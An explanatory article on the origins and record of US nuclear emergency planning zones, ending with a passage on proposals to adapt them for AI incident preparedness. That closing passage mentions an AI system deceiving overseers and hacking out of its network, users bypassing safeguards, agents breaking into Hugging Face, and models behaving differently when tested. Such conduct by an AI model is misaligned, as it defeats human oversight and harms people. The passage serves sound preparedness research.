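# Nuclear emergency planning zones as a template for AI incident preparedness

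## What are the 10-mile and 50-mile zones, and how were they chosen?

An emergency planning zone (EPZ) is an area around a nuclear power plant where authorities plan, before any accident, how to protect the public from radiation. Large commercial nuclear plants in the United States have two. Within about 10 miles, officials plan for the plume exposure pathway, which is exposure to a passing radioactive cloud and what it deposits. Within about 50 miles, they plan for the ingestion exposure pathway, which is exposure through contaminated food and water, especially milk. Steps that reduce the public's exposure are called protective actions. Near the plant, they usually involve evacuating or staying indoors. Farther out, they may only involve moving dairy cows off pasture and onto stored feed.

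The zones are part of a system of plans, drills and warning rules that the United States made compulsory after a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Some people who worry about severe AI incidents, in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to doing so, have looked to nuclear safety for a model of how to prepare. How much of that model could apply to AI depends on what the zones are for and why they extend 10 and 50 miles.

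The 10-mile and 50-mile zones slightly predate the Three Mile Island accident, though popular accounts often treat them as a lesson from it. A joint task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed both distances in December 1978 in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (NUREG-0396; Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978). The zones were advisory at first. In July 1979, four months after the accident, NRC staff recommended that the commissioners adopt them as policy. The commissioners did so that October and made the zones mandatory in August 1980.

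### From accidents to distances

The work began in 1976, when the heads of state radiation-control programmes asked the NRC to name the most severe accident for which offsite agencies should plan. The task force declined to name one, because reactor accidents differ in what they release, how much and how fast, and a plan tailored to one may fail in another. A county that had rehearsed only a slow leak with a day's warning would be unprepared for a release within the hour, while one that had prepared only for the worst case might evacuate people when staying indoors with the windows closed would have been enough. Collins and colleagues therefore offered a planning basis consisting of a set of distances, times and kinds of radioactive material that together cover a wide range of accidents.

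To get from a range of accidents to a distance, the task force needed a dose at which action becomes worthwhile. The EPA had published such doses in 1975 and called them protective action guides (PAGs). Officials project the dose people will receive without protective action, and they act if it reaches the guide. For the radioactive cloud, the EPA gave a range of 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid, the gland in the neck that concentrates iodine. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. An average American now receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from all sources, natural and medical.) A PAG is a trigger for action and does not define an acceptable dose. It also excludes any dose people have already received, because no protective action can undo that.

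The task force then weighed four ways of deciding how far out to plan. The first was to multiply each accident's probability by its harm, and plan for reactors to the same extent that communities plan for other hazards of equal risk. By the estimates of the day, this would have justified very little planning, because reactor accidents were a smaller risk than many hazards that had no special plans. The second was to ignore every accident below a chosen probability, but there was no agreed cut-off, and a strict one would have excluded core melts. The third, cost-effectiveness, meant extending the zone until another mile would add too little protection to justify its cost. That required a price on avoided radiation and a good estimate of how much dose a plan saves. The task force chose the fourth approach, which was to base the distance on the consequences of accidents. It examined what a full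 spectrum of accidents would do at each distance, and used probability only to keep the rarest and worst combinations of accident and weather from setting the boundary on their own.

An appendix to NUREG-0396 contains the calculations. The mildest cases were the design-basis accidents, which engineers already had to show a plant could withstand. Even under pessimistic assumptions about leakage and weather, doses beyond 10 miles did not exceed the upper guides (5 rem to the whole body, 25 rem to the thyroid) at any site in the sample. At more than 70 per cent of the plants, doses at that distance also stayed under the lower guides.

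Core melts are worse, and the task force assessed them using the Reactor Safety Study, a large probabilistic analysis that the NRC published in 1975. That study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The harm depends mainly on where the molten fuel goes. If it melts through the concrete floor of the containment building, the ground holds back most of the radioactive material, but if the containment fails above ground, a great deal can escape into the air. The task force averaged over both kinds of failure and many weather conditions to estimate the chance that, after a core melt, a person in the plume's path who took no protective action would receive more than the guide dose. That chance was about 70 per cent at 2 miles, 40 at 5 miles and 30 at 10 miles.

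The task force expected that in about 30 per cent of core melts, doses beyond the zone's edge would be high enough to call for action. This was tolerable partly because core melts were unlikely. With a one in 20,000 chance of a melt per reactor per year, the chance of a melt causing such doses was about one in 67,000. Across the roughly 70 reactors then running in the United States, that was around one in a thousand each year.

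Those figures fall quickly near the plant and then flatten, with no sharp drop at 10 miles. However, the chance of a dose above 200 rem, the level at which serious early injuries begin, does fall steeply at around 10 miles. The 10-mile boundary therefore contains nearly all the places where people might be killed or made ill within weeks, and most, but by no means all, of the places where officials would want to act to reduce later cancers. The task force also argued that communities that had planned in detail out to 10 miles would have the staff, communications and habits to extend their response farther if they had to.

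In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. This affects the percentages above less than one might expect, because they describe what happens once a core has melted. If melts were ten times more likely than the study estimated, the 30 per cent figure would not change. The percentages do depend on how much material escapes and how the weather carries it, and those estimates were uncertain too. Ten miles is best read as a round number that several imperfect calculations could support.

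### Why 50 miles for food

The 50-mile zone exists mostly because iodine-131 can contaminate milk. The iodine settles on grass over a wide area, cows eat the grass, and the iodine passes into their milk within a day or two. When an infant drinks the milk, the iodine concentrates in the infant's very small thyroid. Milk can therefore be unsafe for babies even where the ground is safe to stand on, so the area of concern is much larger than the area people need to evacuate.

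Collins and colleagues chose 50 miles for the larger zone because they expected the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recommend measures such as putting dairy cows on stored feed at a projected dose as low as about 1.5 rem to an infant's thyroid. They noted that a zone of about 25 miles would have met their aims if the older federal figure of 10 rem had remained in place. The lower threshold thus doubled the radius and quadrupled the area, from roughly 2,000 to 7,900 square miles, without any change in what a reactor might release. The FDA adopted 1.5 rem in 1982 and raised the figure to 5 rem in 1998, but the zone stayed at 50 miles.

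Physical reasons also supported a 50-mile limit. Over that distance, the wind usually shifts and spreads the plume, and much of the particulate matter falls to the ground. The task force also judged that the chance of exceeding the food guides at 50 miles was comparable with the chance of exceeding the plume guides at 10, so the two zones offer about the same degree of protection. Because milk travels by lorry, plans had to include any dairy plant that processes milk from inside the zone, even if the plant is outside it.

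### Time, and the choice between shelter and evacuation

Besides distances, the task force's planning basis included a table of times. A release to the atmosphere may begin anywhere from half an hour to a day after the failure that starts the accident, and may last from half an hour to several days. The released material takes half an hour to two hours to travel 5 miles and one to four hours to travel 10, which corresponds to winds of 2.5 to 10 miles an hour.

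Suppose a town 10 miles downwind needs four hours to evacuate. In the fastest case, the plume arrives an hour and a half after the accident starts (half an hour until the release, then an hour of travel). In the slowest case, it arrives after 28 hours.

With 28 hours before the plume arrives, evacuation is the clear choice because everyone can leave in time and receive no dose. With only an hour and a half, some of it already spent on diagnosis and warnings, an evacuation order would put much of the town in traffic as the plume passed over, and cars give little protection. If the release is likely to be brief, people are better off staying indoors with the windows shut and the ventilation off, then leaving the contaminated area once the plume has passed.

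Choosing between shelter and evacuation is harder in the middle of the range. Shelter works best against a short release, because outside air leaks into a house over a few hours. It also depends on the building. According to federal planning figures of the period, a wooden house without a basement blocks only about a tenth of the gamma radiation from a passing cloud, while a large office building blocks four-fifths or more. If the release will last two days, evacuating late through some contamination may still expose people to less radiation than a long stay in a wooden house. Officials therefore need to know when the plume will arrive, how long it will last and how long evacuation will take. They can work out only the evacuation time in advance, which is why the NRC requires plant operators to estimate it.

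### What the zone is not

The 10-mile zone is an area for planning, and in most emergencies officials would act in only part of it. A plume follows the wind, so people upwind may need to do nothing. Since the 1990s, the NRC's guidance for the most serious class of emergency has been to act first in a keyhole-shaped area, which covers everyone within about 2 miles of the plant and those within about 5 miles downwind, and to extend it as conditions require. The zone is only roughly circular, because planners adjust its edge to follow roads, rivers and county lines so that officials don't have to evacuate only half of a village, which is hard to do.

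The task force accepted that the worst accidents would call for protective actions outside the zone, as the 30 per cent figure implies. Officials would improvise there, using the organisation, radio links and monitoring teams already set up under the detailed plans. Whether that is good enough is one of the oldest disputes about the zones, and the answer depends on whether a response practised for the zone can be extended beyond it.

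For the 10-mile zone, Collins and colleagues explicitly ruled out requiring special fallout shelters, stockpiles of protective equipment or animal feed, new medical facilities for the general public, or public participation in drills. They mostly wanted organisation, including early decisions, working telephone numbers and people who knew who was in charge. These modest requirements were politically useful because they kept the zones cheap. They also fit the reasoning behind the zones, that the hard part of an emergency is using the first few hours well.

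### How advice became a condition of the licence

Until 1980, emergency planning for the area outside a nuclear plant was largely voluntary. The NRC reviewed a state's plan if the state asked, and a reactor could run in a state with no federally approved plan. Three Mile Island did, so local officials had to improvise evacuation plans during the accident.

The 1980 rule required a company seeking an operating licence, or wanting to keep operating, to submit the emergency plans of the surrounding state and local governments (the offsite plan) along with its own. The NRC had to decide whether the two together gave "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The words "can and will" cover both capability and intention. Plants already running had until 1 April 1981 to put the plans into effect, following the timetable NRC staff had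 set out in the draft.

That test was still in the licensing regulation in July 2026, as shown in *Emergency plans* in the eCFR, the government's online version of the text. Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2026), the separate licensing route that the NRC created for newer reactor designs in March 2026, also keeps it. Zone size is more flexible, because under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), developers of such plants may follow an alternative framework that ties planning to the consequences of their design.

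The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), created within days of the Three Mile Island accident, assesses the offsite plans. The NRC assesses the plant's own plan, reviews FEMA's findings and decides on the licence. A memorandum of understanding between the two agencies covers difficult cases, such as what the NRC does about a licence if FEMA withdraws its approval of a state's plan, or how the agencies check that a plan still works after a natural disaster has damaged the roads and sirens it relies on.

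The rule contains 16 planning standards, which the two agencies turned into detailed criteria in a joint document, NUREG-0654, in November 1980. The standards cover who is responsible for what, who is on shift, who trains the responders and who keeps the plan up to date. They also cover equipment, communications, radiation measurement, exposure limits for emergency workers, arrangements with hospitals, regular information for residents, and recovery. The tenth standard requires a range of protective actions for the plume zone. The NRC amended it in 2001 after petitions from Peter Crane. The NRC's *Production and utilization facilities; domestic licensing* now requires planners to consider potassium iodide, a pill that fills the thyroid with harmless iodine before radioactive iodine can reach it.

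Another standard requires a common severity scale, so that a plant operator and a county dispatcher use each term the same way. The scale has four emergency classes.

| Emergency class | State of the plant | Response outside the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining; no release that needs an offsite response | The plant informs state and local authorities |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so; any release is a small fraction of the PAGs | Key staff stand by and emergency centres start up |
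| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will; doses above the PAGs only near the site boundary | Authorities staff the centres fully, send out monitoring teams and keep the public informed |
| General emergency | Core damage has begun or is imminent and containment may fail; doses may exceed the PAGs well beyond the site | The plant recommends protective actions; authorities decide on them and alert the public |

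Operators choose the emergency class mainly by the condition of the plant, using a list of instrument readings and equipment failures that they prepared beforehand. They can declare a general emergency while radiation levels outside the fence are still normal. If they waited for monitors in the nearest town to detect a plume, most of the useful hours would be gone.

The deadlines are short for the same reason. An operator must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. For the most urgent cases, the NRC staff's 1980 draft called for warning the public within 15 minutes of officials learning of the danger. In 2011 the NRC added an earlier limit, giving operators 15 minutes to recognise and declare an emergency once there are signs of one. Together these steps can take 45 minutes. In the fastest accident in the task force's table, the plume reaches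 5 miles after an hour and 10 miles after an hour and a half. Residents would then have about 15 minutes at 5 miles and 45 minutes at 10 miles, which is enough time to get indoors but seldom enough to leave.

A plant's operators and the surrounding governments test their emergency response by acting out a simulated accident while federal evaluators watch. They do this before the plant starts up and every two years afterwards. If the NRC finds that preparedness around an operating plant no longer gives reasonable assurance that the public can be protected, and nobody corrects the problem within four months, it must consider shutting the reactor down.

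Under this arrangement, a company's licence depends on work the company does not control. A county that opposed a plant could hold up the licence by refusing to plan for an emergency. In 1987 the NRC responded by allowing itself to evaluate a plan written by the utility alone. It presumes that in a real emergency local officials would do their best to protect the public and would generally follow the utility's plan.

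## Have the zones and plans worked?

Nobody knows how a full American offsite plan would perform in a severe reactor accident, because the United States has not had one since the plans became compulsory in 1980. Since then, a few plants have declared a site area emergency, the second-highest class. None has declared a general emergency, the highest, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The evidence comes from one accident before the rule, accidents abroad, exercises, and licensing disputes.

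### Three Mile Island

In 1979 the NRC expected the owner of Three Mile Island to plan only for the area within about 2 miles of the plant. The surrounding counties had rough plans out to 5 miles. Operators declared a general emergency at 7.24 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March, but the state did not advise anyone to leave for two days.

On Friday morning a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above one of the plant's vent stacks. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that a suspected leak would produce the same dose rate on the ground outside the plant, and they took the reading as confirmation. Harold Collins, who had co-written the 1978 planning document, telephoned the state to recommend evacuating people as far as 10 miles away. State radiation officials, who knew the reading came from directly above the stack, objected. Governor Dick Thornburgh first advised everyone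 within 10 miles to stay indoors. At about 12.30, after speaking to the NRC's chairman, he advised pregnant women and pre-school children within 5 miles to leave until further notice, and closed the schools in that area.

This advice applied to roughly 3,500 people. A telephone survey for the NRC later estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, about two in five residents. They typically went about 100 miles. Most said the situation had seemed dangerous, and four in five said the information they got was confusing. Researchers use the term "evacuation shadow" for departures by people who were not advised to leave.

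Under the protective action guides, nobody needed to evacuate during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The average dose to people in the area was about 1 millirem, a thousandth of the lower guide for the whole body. Officials acted because they didn't know what the reactor might do next. Over the weekend after the accident began, they tried to extend the county plans to 20 miles, an area with some 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison, but they never had to use the extended plans.

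The President's Commission on the accident recommended that states have offsite plans, evaluated by FEMA, before a utility could get an operating licence. The NRC declared that it now regarded emergency planning as equal to siting and design in protecting the public. The accident had shown that local governments were unprepared. It provided much less evidence about whether prepared governments would do well, because most people who left did so by choice, over several days and on open roads.

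### Fukushima and the cost of leaving

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 are the closest thing to a test of zone planning at a large plant of Western design. Japan then planned for a zone of 8 to 10 kilometres (5 to 6 miles). An earthquake cut the plant's outside power at 14.46 on 11 March, and a tsunami disabled the emergency supply about an hour later. Operators notified the government of a nuclear emergency at 16.45, but the first evacuation order came four hours later. *Resilient Design in Nuclear Energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the orders that followed.

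| Time (March 2011) | Order |
|---|---|
| 11th, 20.50 | Leave within 2 km (about 1 mile) |
| 11th, about 21.20 | Leave within 3 km (2 miles); stay indoors from 3 to 10 km |
| 12th, 05.44 | Leave within 10 km (6 miles) |
| 12th, 18.25 | Leave within 20 km (12 miles) |
| 15th, 11.00 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km (12 to 19 miles) |

A family 15 kilometres away was thus outside every zone on the first night, and by the next evening it had orders to leave. Some households moved several times as the evacuation zone expanded. The circular zones also matched the contamination poorly. The wind carried much of the worst contamination north-west over the village of Iitate, most of which lay beyond the 30-kilometre line. The government did not tell Iitate's residents to leave until April.

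The authorities would not let operators vent the first damaged reactor until people nearby had evacuated. Ayoub and colleagues point out that the wind blew out to sea all morning on 12 March but had turned inland by the time operators vented, at 14.30. Nobody had considered the wind when timing the venting. Waiting for the evacuation, which was meant to protect residents, may have increased the contamination of their land.

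Hospitals fared worst. Patients still inside the 20-kilometre zone began to leave early on 14 March, with no destination arranged. Many travelled more than 200 kilometres, with few medical staff, before a facility would admit them. Japan's parliamentary inquiry counted about 60 deaths by the end of March among patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant. Many probably died of hypothermia, dehydration or interrupted treatment.

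Staying indoors also caused problems. After the order of 15 March, deliveries of food and other supplies to the sheltering area fell sharply because drivers feared the radiation. Shelter orders work for hours or perhaps a couple of days, but this one lasted for weeks.

Planners had treated an earthquake and a nuclear accident as separate events. According to the parliamentary inquiry, Niigata prefecture wanted to rehearse the two together in 2010, after an earthquake damaged a plant there, but the national regulator discouraged it and the prefecture rehearsed an accident in heavy snow instead. At Fukushima, the emergency centre meant to direct the offsite response was about 5 kilometres from the plant. The earthquake knocked out its power and most of its communications, it had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, and its staff abandoned it on 15 March.

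Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster rather than to the earthquake and tsunami themselves. Many of the dead were old people who declined after repeated moves. The figure is an upper limit on deaths from the nuclear evacuation, because the local panels that certified deaths for compensation did not separate people who fled radiation from those who had lost their homes to the tsunami. In a better-controlled study, the epidemiologist Shuhei Nomura and colleagues followed the residents of five nursing homes that evacuated and found in 2013 that their death rate had risen to 2.7 times its earlier level. The rise varied widely between homes, which suggests that the care taken over a move matters as much as the decision to make it. Direct exposure to radiation, by contrast, has caused no reported harm to public health, according to Ayoub and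 colleagues. That is partly because people left, so the comparison doesn't show that everyone should have stayed.

American planners had underrated the danger of evacuating. When the EPA revised its guides in 1992, it counted that danger mainly as the risk of a car journey. That may be about right for a healthy adult with a car. Moving a patient on a drip is far riskier, so a radiation dose that justifies evacuating a healthy adult may not be high enough to justify moving the patient, at least until an ambulance and a bed are available.

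The case for planning a wide food zone looks stronger. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet authorities were slow to stop children drinking contaminated milk, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer. Japan set emergency food limits within a week of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and soon halted milk shipments from the prefecture, which helped keep thyroid doses much lower. Some precautions extended beyond 50 miles. In late March, Tokyo, about 140 miles from the plant, briefly advised parents not to give infants tap water.

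### Shoreham and the power to refuse

Three Mile Island's evacuation shadow soon became an argument against another plant. The Long Island Lighting Company was finishing a reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. In February 1983 the government of Suffolk County, which had begun work on an emergency plan, concluded that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. Its consultants surveyed residents and predicted that many people outside the zone would also drive away. Long Island is long and narrow, so people east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county.

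The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. A state court ruled in 1985 that a private company could not exercise police powers. The company could still test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power, because a low-power licence does not require a finding about offsite plans. That exception was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The company rehearsed its plan in February 1986 without the county or the state, and an NRC licensing board found fundamental flaws in the result.

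The NRC's 1987 rule on utility-written plans allowed the commission to grant Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. But in February the company had already agreed with the state to close the plant and sell it to a public authority for one dollar. Shoreham had cost nearly $6 billion and never ran commercially.

The county's refusal was one of several causes. Costs had multiplied before the dispute began, and Chernobyl hardened local opinion. But each year of delay added interest on a finished plant that earned nothing, which gave the company a reason to settle. Massachusetts also refused to plan for its towns inside the zone around the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Seabrook's owners held out, though one went bankrupt in the meantime, and got their full-power licence in 1990 under the same rule.

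The county's veto came from its control of the police and the roads, without which the company could not meet the licence condition. The county had no authority over reactor safety, which federal law reserves to the NRC. Its refusal to take part might look like obstruction, or it might show that the condition worked as intended, since the people who would have to carry out the evacuation had said it was impossible. The 1987 rule took most of that veto away. Officials who had refused to rehearse would probably still try to protect people, but they might not do it well without the practice that the 1980 rule was meant to ensure.

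### What exercises find

The NRC requires plants to hold further drills between the exercises held every two years. During the exercises, federal evaluators check, for example, whether operators classify the emergency correctly, how quickly the warning reaches the county, and whether officials choose a sensible protective action. They can require a county to repeat a task it has failed. Because the public does not take part, an exercise can show that officials know how to order an evacuation, but not how traffic would move during one.

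A much larger exercise, Cobalt Magnet 2025, tested the response after a radioactive release. The US National Nuclear Security Administration led it from 14 to 21 March 2025, with more than 3,000 participants from over 100 organisations. In the scenario, an accident at a fictional plant in south-east Michigan led to an alert and then a site area emergency on Friday, and the first release came on Monday. On Tuesday a second release sent a plume across Lake Erie into Ontario, which brought in the Canadian authorities.

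Participants submitted more than 1,800 observations, which the organisers reduced to 31 areas for improvement and 28 good practices. *Exercise Update* (2026), a summary from the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), lists 10 of the improvements under situational assessment (working out what is happening) and nine under coordination. Only two concerned public information and warning. Teams did best when they combined technical data with operational decisions early, but they needed agreed ways to check the data and explain it to officials without technical training. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, people received a correct measurement but misunderstood what it measured.

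Cobalt Magnet's organisers chose not to grade the exercise, which made it easier for players to improvise and admit mistakes but means there is no pass rate to report. The exercise tested endurance and cross-border cooperation far more than speed. Responders had about three days between the alert and the first release, whereas the 1978 planning basis allows for as little as half an hour.

Non-nuclear emergencies provide some further evidence. After a gunman attacked two military sites in Chattanooga in July 2015, local officials used the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear press centre for about a week and drew on contacts they had made in drills, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. In a 2005 review for the NRC, Sandia National Laboratories found that 50 large American evacuations, most of them from fires, floods, storms and chemical spills, had generally gone well. People outside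 the official area also left in about a third of the cases, but they seldom delayed the other evacuees. Fear of radiation may lead more people outside the area to leave than fear of a flood does, though, and the only American measurement of that comes from Three Mile Island.

### Is 10 miles too small?

On 16 March 2011 the US government advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from Fukushima Daiichi, although it required detailed evacuation plans only within 10 miles of US plants. In December 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, called the 10-mile limit arbitrary and asked for larger zones based on a scientific assessment of who is at risk around each plant. About 120 million Americans lived within 50 miles of a reactor. Around Indian Point, a plant north of New York City that has since closed, more than 250,000 people lived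 within 10 miles and 17 million within 50.

The 50-mile advice is weaker evidence than it looks. NRC staff had little information from the site, and they assumed very severe damage to several reactors and to a pool of spent fuel that later proved to be intact. Measurements showed that doses across most of the land within 50 miles were far below the staff's projections. Still, an American governor might have equally poor information and choose the same distance.

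In 2012 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, petitioned the NRC to extend the plume zone to 25 miles. The NRC refused in 2014, saying that the existing zones gave adequate protection and that officials could extend a response beyond them. The industry makes the same argument, and adds that in newer NRC modelling, severe accidents developed more slowly and released much less than the studies of the 1970s had estimated. That modelling is reasonable evidence about reactors, though it covered only a few accident sequences at two plants. It provides no evidence that the plans work, because it assumed that 99.5 per cent of residents would evacuate as instructed. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC knew too little about how people beyond 10 miles would respond, including whether they would obstruct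 the evacuation of those inside.

Fukushima offers evidence both for and against larger zones. Evacuation reached 12 miles within about 28 hours, just beyond the 10-mile zone used in American plans, and later extended much farther to the north-west. The deaths among evacuees, on the other hand, are a reason to move fewer people. But planning for an area doesn't require evacuating it. The patients who died on the road died largely because nobody had arranged beds and ambulances in advance. With a larger planning zone, more hospitals would have had such arrangements without being required to evacuate. A larger zone does cost money, though, and may lead people 20 miles away to think they should flee. Japan has since adopted a 5-kilometre zone for immediate action and a 30-kilometre (19-mile) zone in which people would mostly stay indoors first. For a large reactor, that seems to fit the evidence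 better than a single zone of 10 or 50 miles.

### Zones sized by dose

American policy has moved the other way. The NRC's 2023 rule for small and advanced reactors lets a developer calculate the size of the plume zone instead of using the standard 10 miles. The developer considers the likelihood, releases and timing of a range of credible accidents, and projects the dose a person outside would receive in the 96 hours after a release begins. The zone covers the area where that dose could exceed 1 rem and where people would need prompt protective action arranged in advance. A small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one, and some designs would release it slowly, so the zone may end at the plant's fence. In that case the NRC requires no dedicated offsite radiological plan. The rule also replaces the fixed 50-mile food zone with a description of how the authorities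 would keep contaminated food and water from the public.

The dose threshold is the bottom of the EPA's range, so in that respect the method follows the 1978 reasoning. But the new zone depends on the developer's analysis, reviewed by the NRC, of a design that may never have run, whereas the old zone was one generous distance for every large plant, drawn around uncertain estimates. If the analysis omits an accident, the county may have no rehearsed response to fall back on. When the NRC proposed the rule, the trade publication Utility Dive reported that some regulators were among those worried about smaller zones. The NRC was also asking then whether an eight-year cycle of drills would be enough for such plants, and whether existing reactors should have the same option. The Federal Register (2020) notice of the proposal had excluded large light-water reactors, which supply nearly all American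 nuclear power.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC announced a proposal to open performance-based emergency planning, with zones fitted to each design, to every type of reactor. Under this approach, an operator must demonstrate a result, such as a timely warning, but has more freedom in how to achieve it. Existing plants could switch or keep their present plans. The text of the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, retains the reasonable-assurance test. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the changes would loosen requirements for exercises before start-up, public warning systems and alterations to plans.

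They would also have planners choose protective actions that do more good than harm. A petition had asked for this, citing the damage to health from long displacement. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025) reports that the NRC agreed to consider it in its rulemaking. This is a sound lesson from Fukushima's nursing homes, but it is a reason to judge better when to move people and offers little reason to have fewer plans for moving them.

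Eleven state attorneys general asked the NRC to withdraw the package. *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) argues that it could replace binding state and local plans with vague descriptions of how a plant will coordinate with responders, and that it could shift costs to taxpayers. In 2016 the industry paid more than $78 million in fees to states and $14 million to local governments for emergency preparedness. The attorneys general accept risk-based planning, but they want affected governments to have authority to approve major changes to zones and offsite requirements. This would restore, through regulation, some of the power that Suffolk County exercised when it refused to take part in emergency planning.

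Comments closed on 31 August, and at the start of December 2026 the package was still a proposal. In late October, Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that the NRC had completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind the package, a separate rule on reusing government test data. The final version of the package was expected in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, gave the date as 29 December. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has acknowledged that the commissioners' review could slip into early 2027. Large plants keep the 10-mile and 50-mile zones until the commissioners act.

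## What have people proposed to borrow for AI incidents?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety policies that explain how they will test a model for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they will add if they find any. These policies mostly cover prevention, with much less on what happens if the safeguards fail and least on what anyone outside the company should do.

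Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that someone has to plan for prevention to fail, because even prevention that is 99 per cent reliable will eventually let something through. The developer, its cloud provider, power grid operators and the government would then each have to guess what the others meant to do. Companies have little reason to fix this alone, because whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. American reactor owners faced much the same problem before the 1980 rule.

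No one seems to have proposed copying the emergency planning zones. People who write about AI emergencies mostly borrow the parts of nuclear regulation that govern the plant and its dealings with the regulator. They borrow much less from the plans for people outside the plant, which the zones exist to support.

### Noticing an incident and reporting it

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to work out what the US government would need in an AI emergency. It considers three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first scenario, a new system makes a company's research ten times faster. Tests suggest that it may soon be able to deceive the scientists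 overseeing it and hack its way out of the company's network. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

The clearest nuclear borrowing in Wasil and colleagues' proposals is the resident inspector. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors working full-time at each American plant, under a programme it expanded after Three Mile Island. Wasil and colleagues want government auditors inside AI companies, with privileged access to security-relevant information. They also recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, response plans with triggers agreed beforehand, and regular drills. Nuclear plants have triggers and drills too, but the general approach comes from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness. An inspector might well have heard about the employees' worries in the first scenario, but the government would still need a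 plan for what to do next. At a nuclear plant, the offsite plan covers this.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, takes more from nuclear regulation, along with rules from aviation and hazardous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, helping with a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency would coordinate containment where necessary. Afterwards the agency could investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to correct the same weakness.

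This definition partly serves the same purpose as a reactor operator's list of instrument readings, because the developer decides most of what counts before anyone is under pressure. It also covers near misses, as the NRC's rules do. In 2024, for example, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut had to report that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core would melt. Ortega acknowledges that a developer that claims little in its case will have little to report, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it could miss incidents during testing, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

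Ortega supports the 24-hour limit by noting that plants must report incidents to the NRC within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. But those reports go to the federal regulator, and plants must notify state and local authorities of a declared emergency within 15 minutes. A day is a sensible allowance for a near miss that needs investigating, but it could be far too long for an attack in progress. In Ortega's own example, a criminal uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out, fortunately before the attack has started.

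The paper also gives evacuation times as examples of governments containing nuclear incidents, about 56 hours at Three Mile Island and 36 hours at Chernobyl. Neither is a good target, because the delay at Three Mile Island was harmless only because the doses were tiny, and people in Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl, were in real danger for a day and a half before buses came. Evacuation protects people while engineers try to stop the release, so neither evacuation contained the incident itself. An AI plan would also need both to protect people and to stop the incident, with different people responsible for each.

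### Agreeing on what counts as an emergency

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to such an incident. Companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate worrying results. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and warning signs, that developers write and practise escalation protocols, and that governments consider compulsory reporting.

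These resemble the emergency classes, exercises and notification used in nuclear planning, though the RAND team's summary of its findings does not present them as nuclear ideas. The classes would be the hardest to reproduce for AI. A reactor operator can classify an emergency by looking up a pressure or temperature in a table, but there is no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control. Somani and colleagues also warn that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

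Mengesha borrows the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety. The scale runs from 1 to 7 and lets people in different countries understand how serious an event is without arguing over terms while it is happening. It is an odd choice for an emergency plan, however, because it is designed for communication and its levels don't prescribe any action. Japan raised Fukushima to level 7 a month after the accident began, long after the most important decisions. The NRC's four emergency classes would suit Mengesha's purpose better, since each comes with a set of notifications and actions.

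### Deciding who would do what

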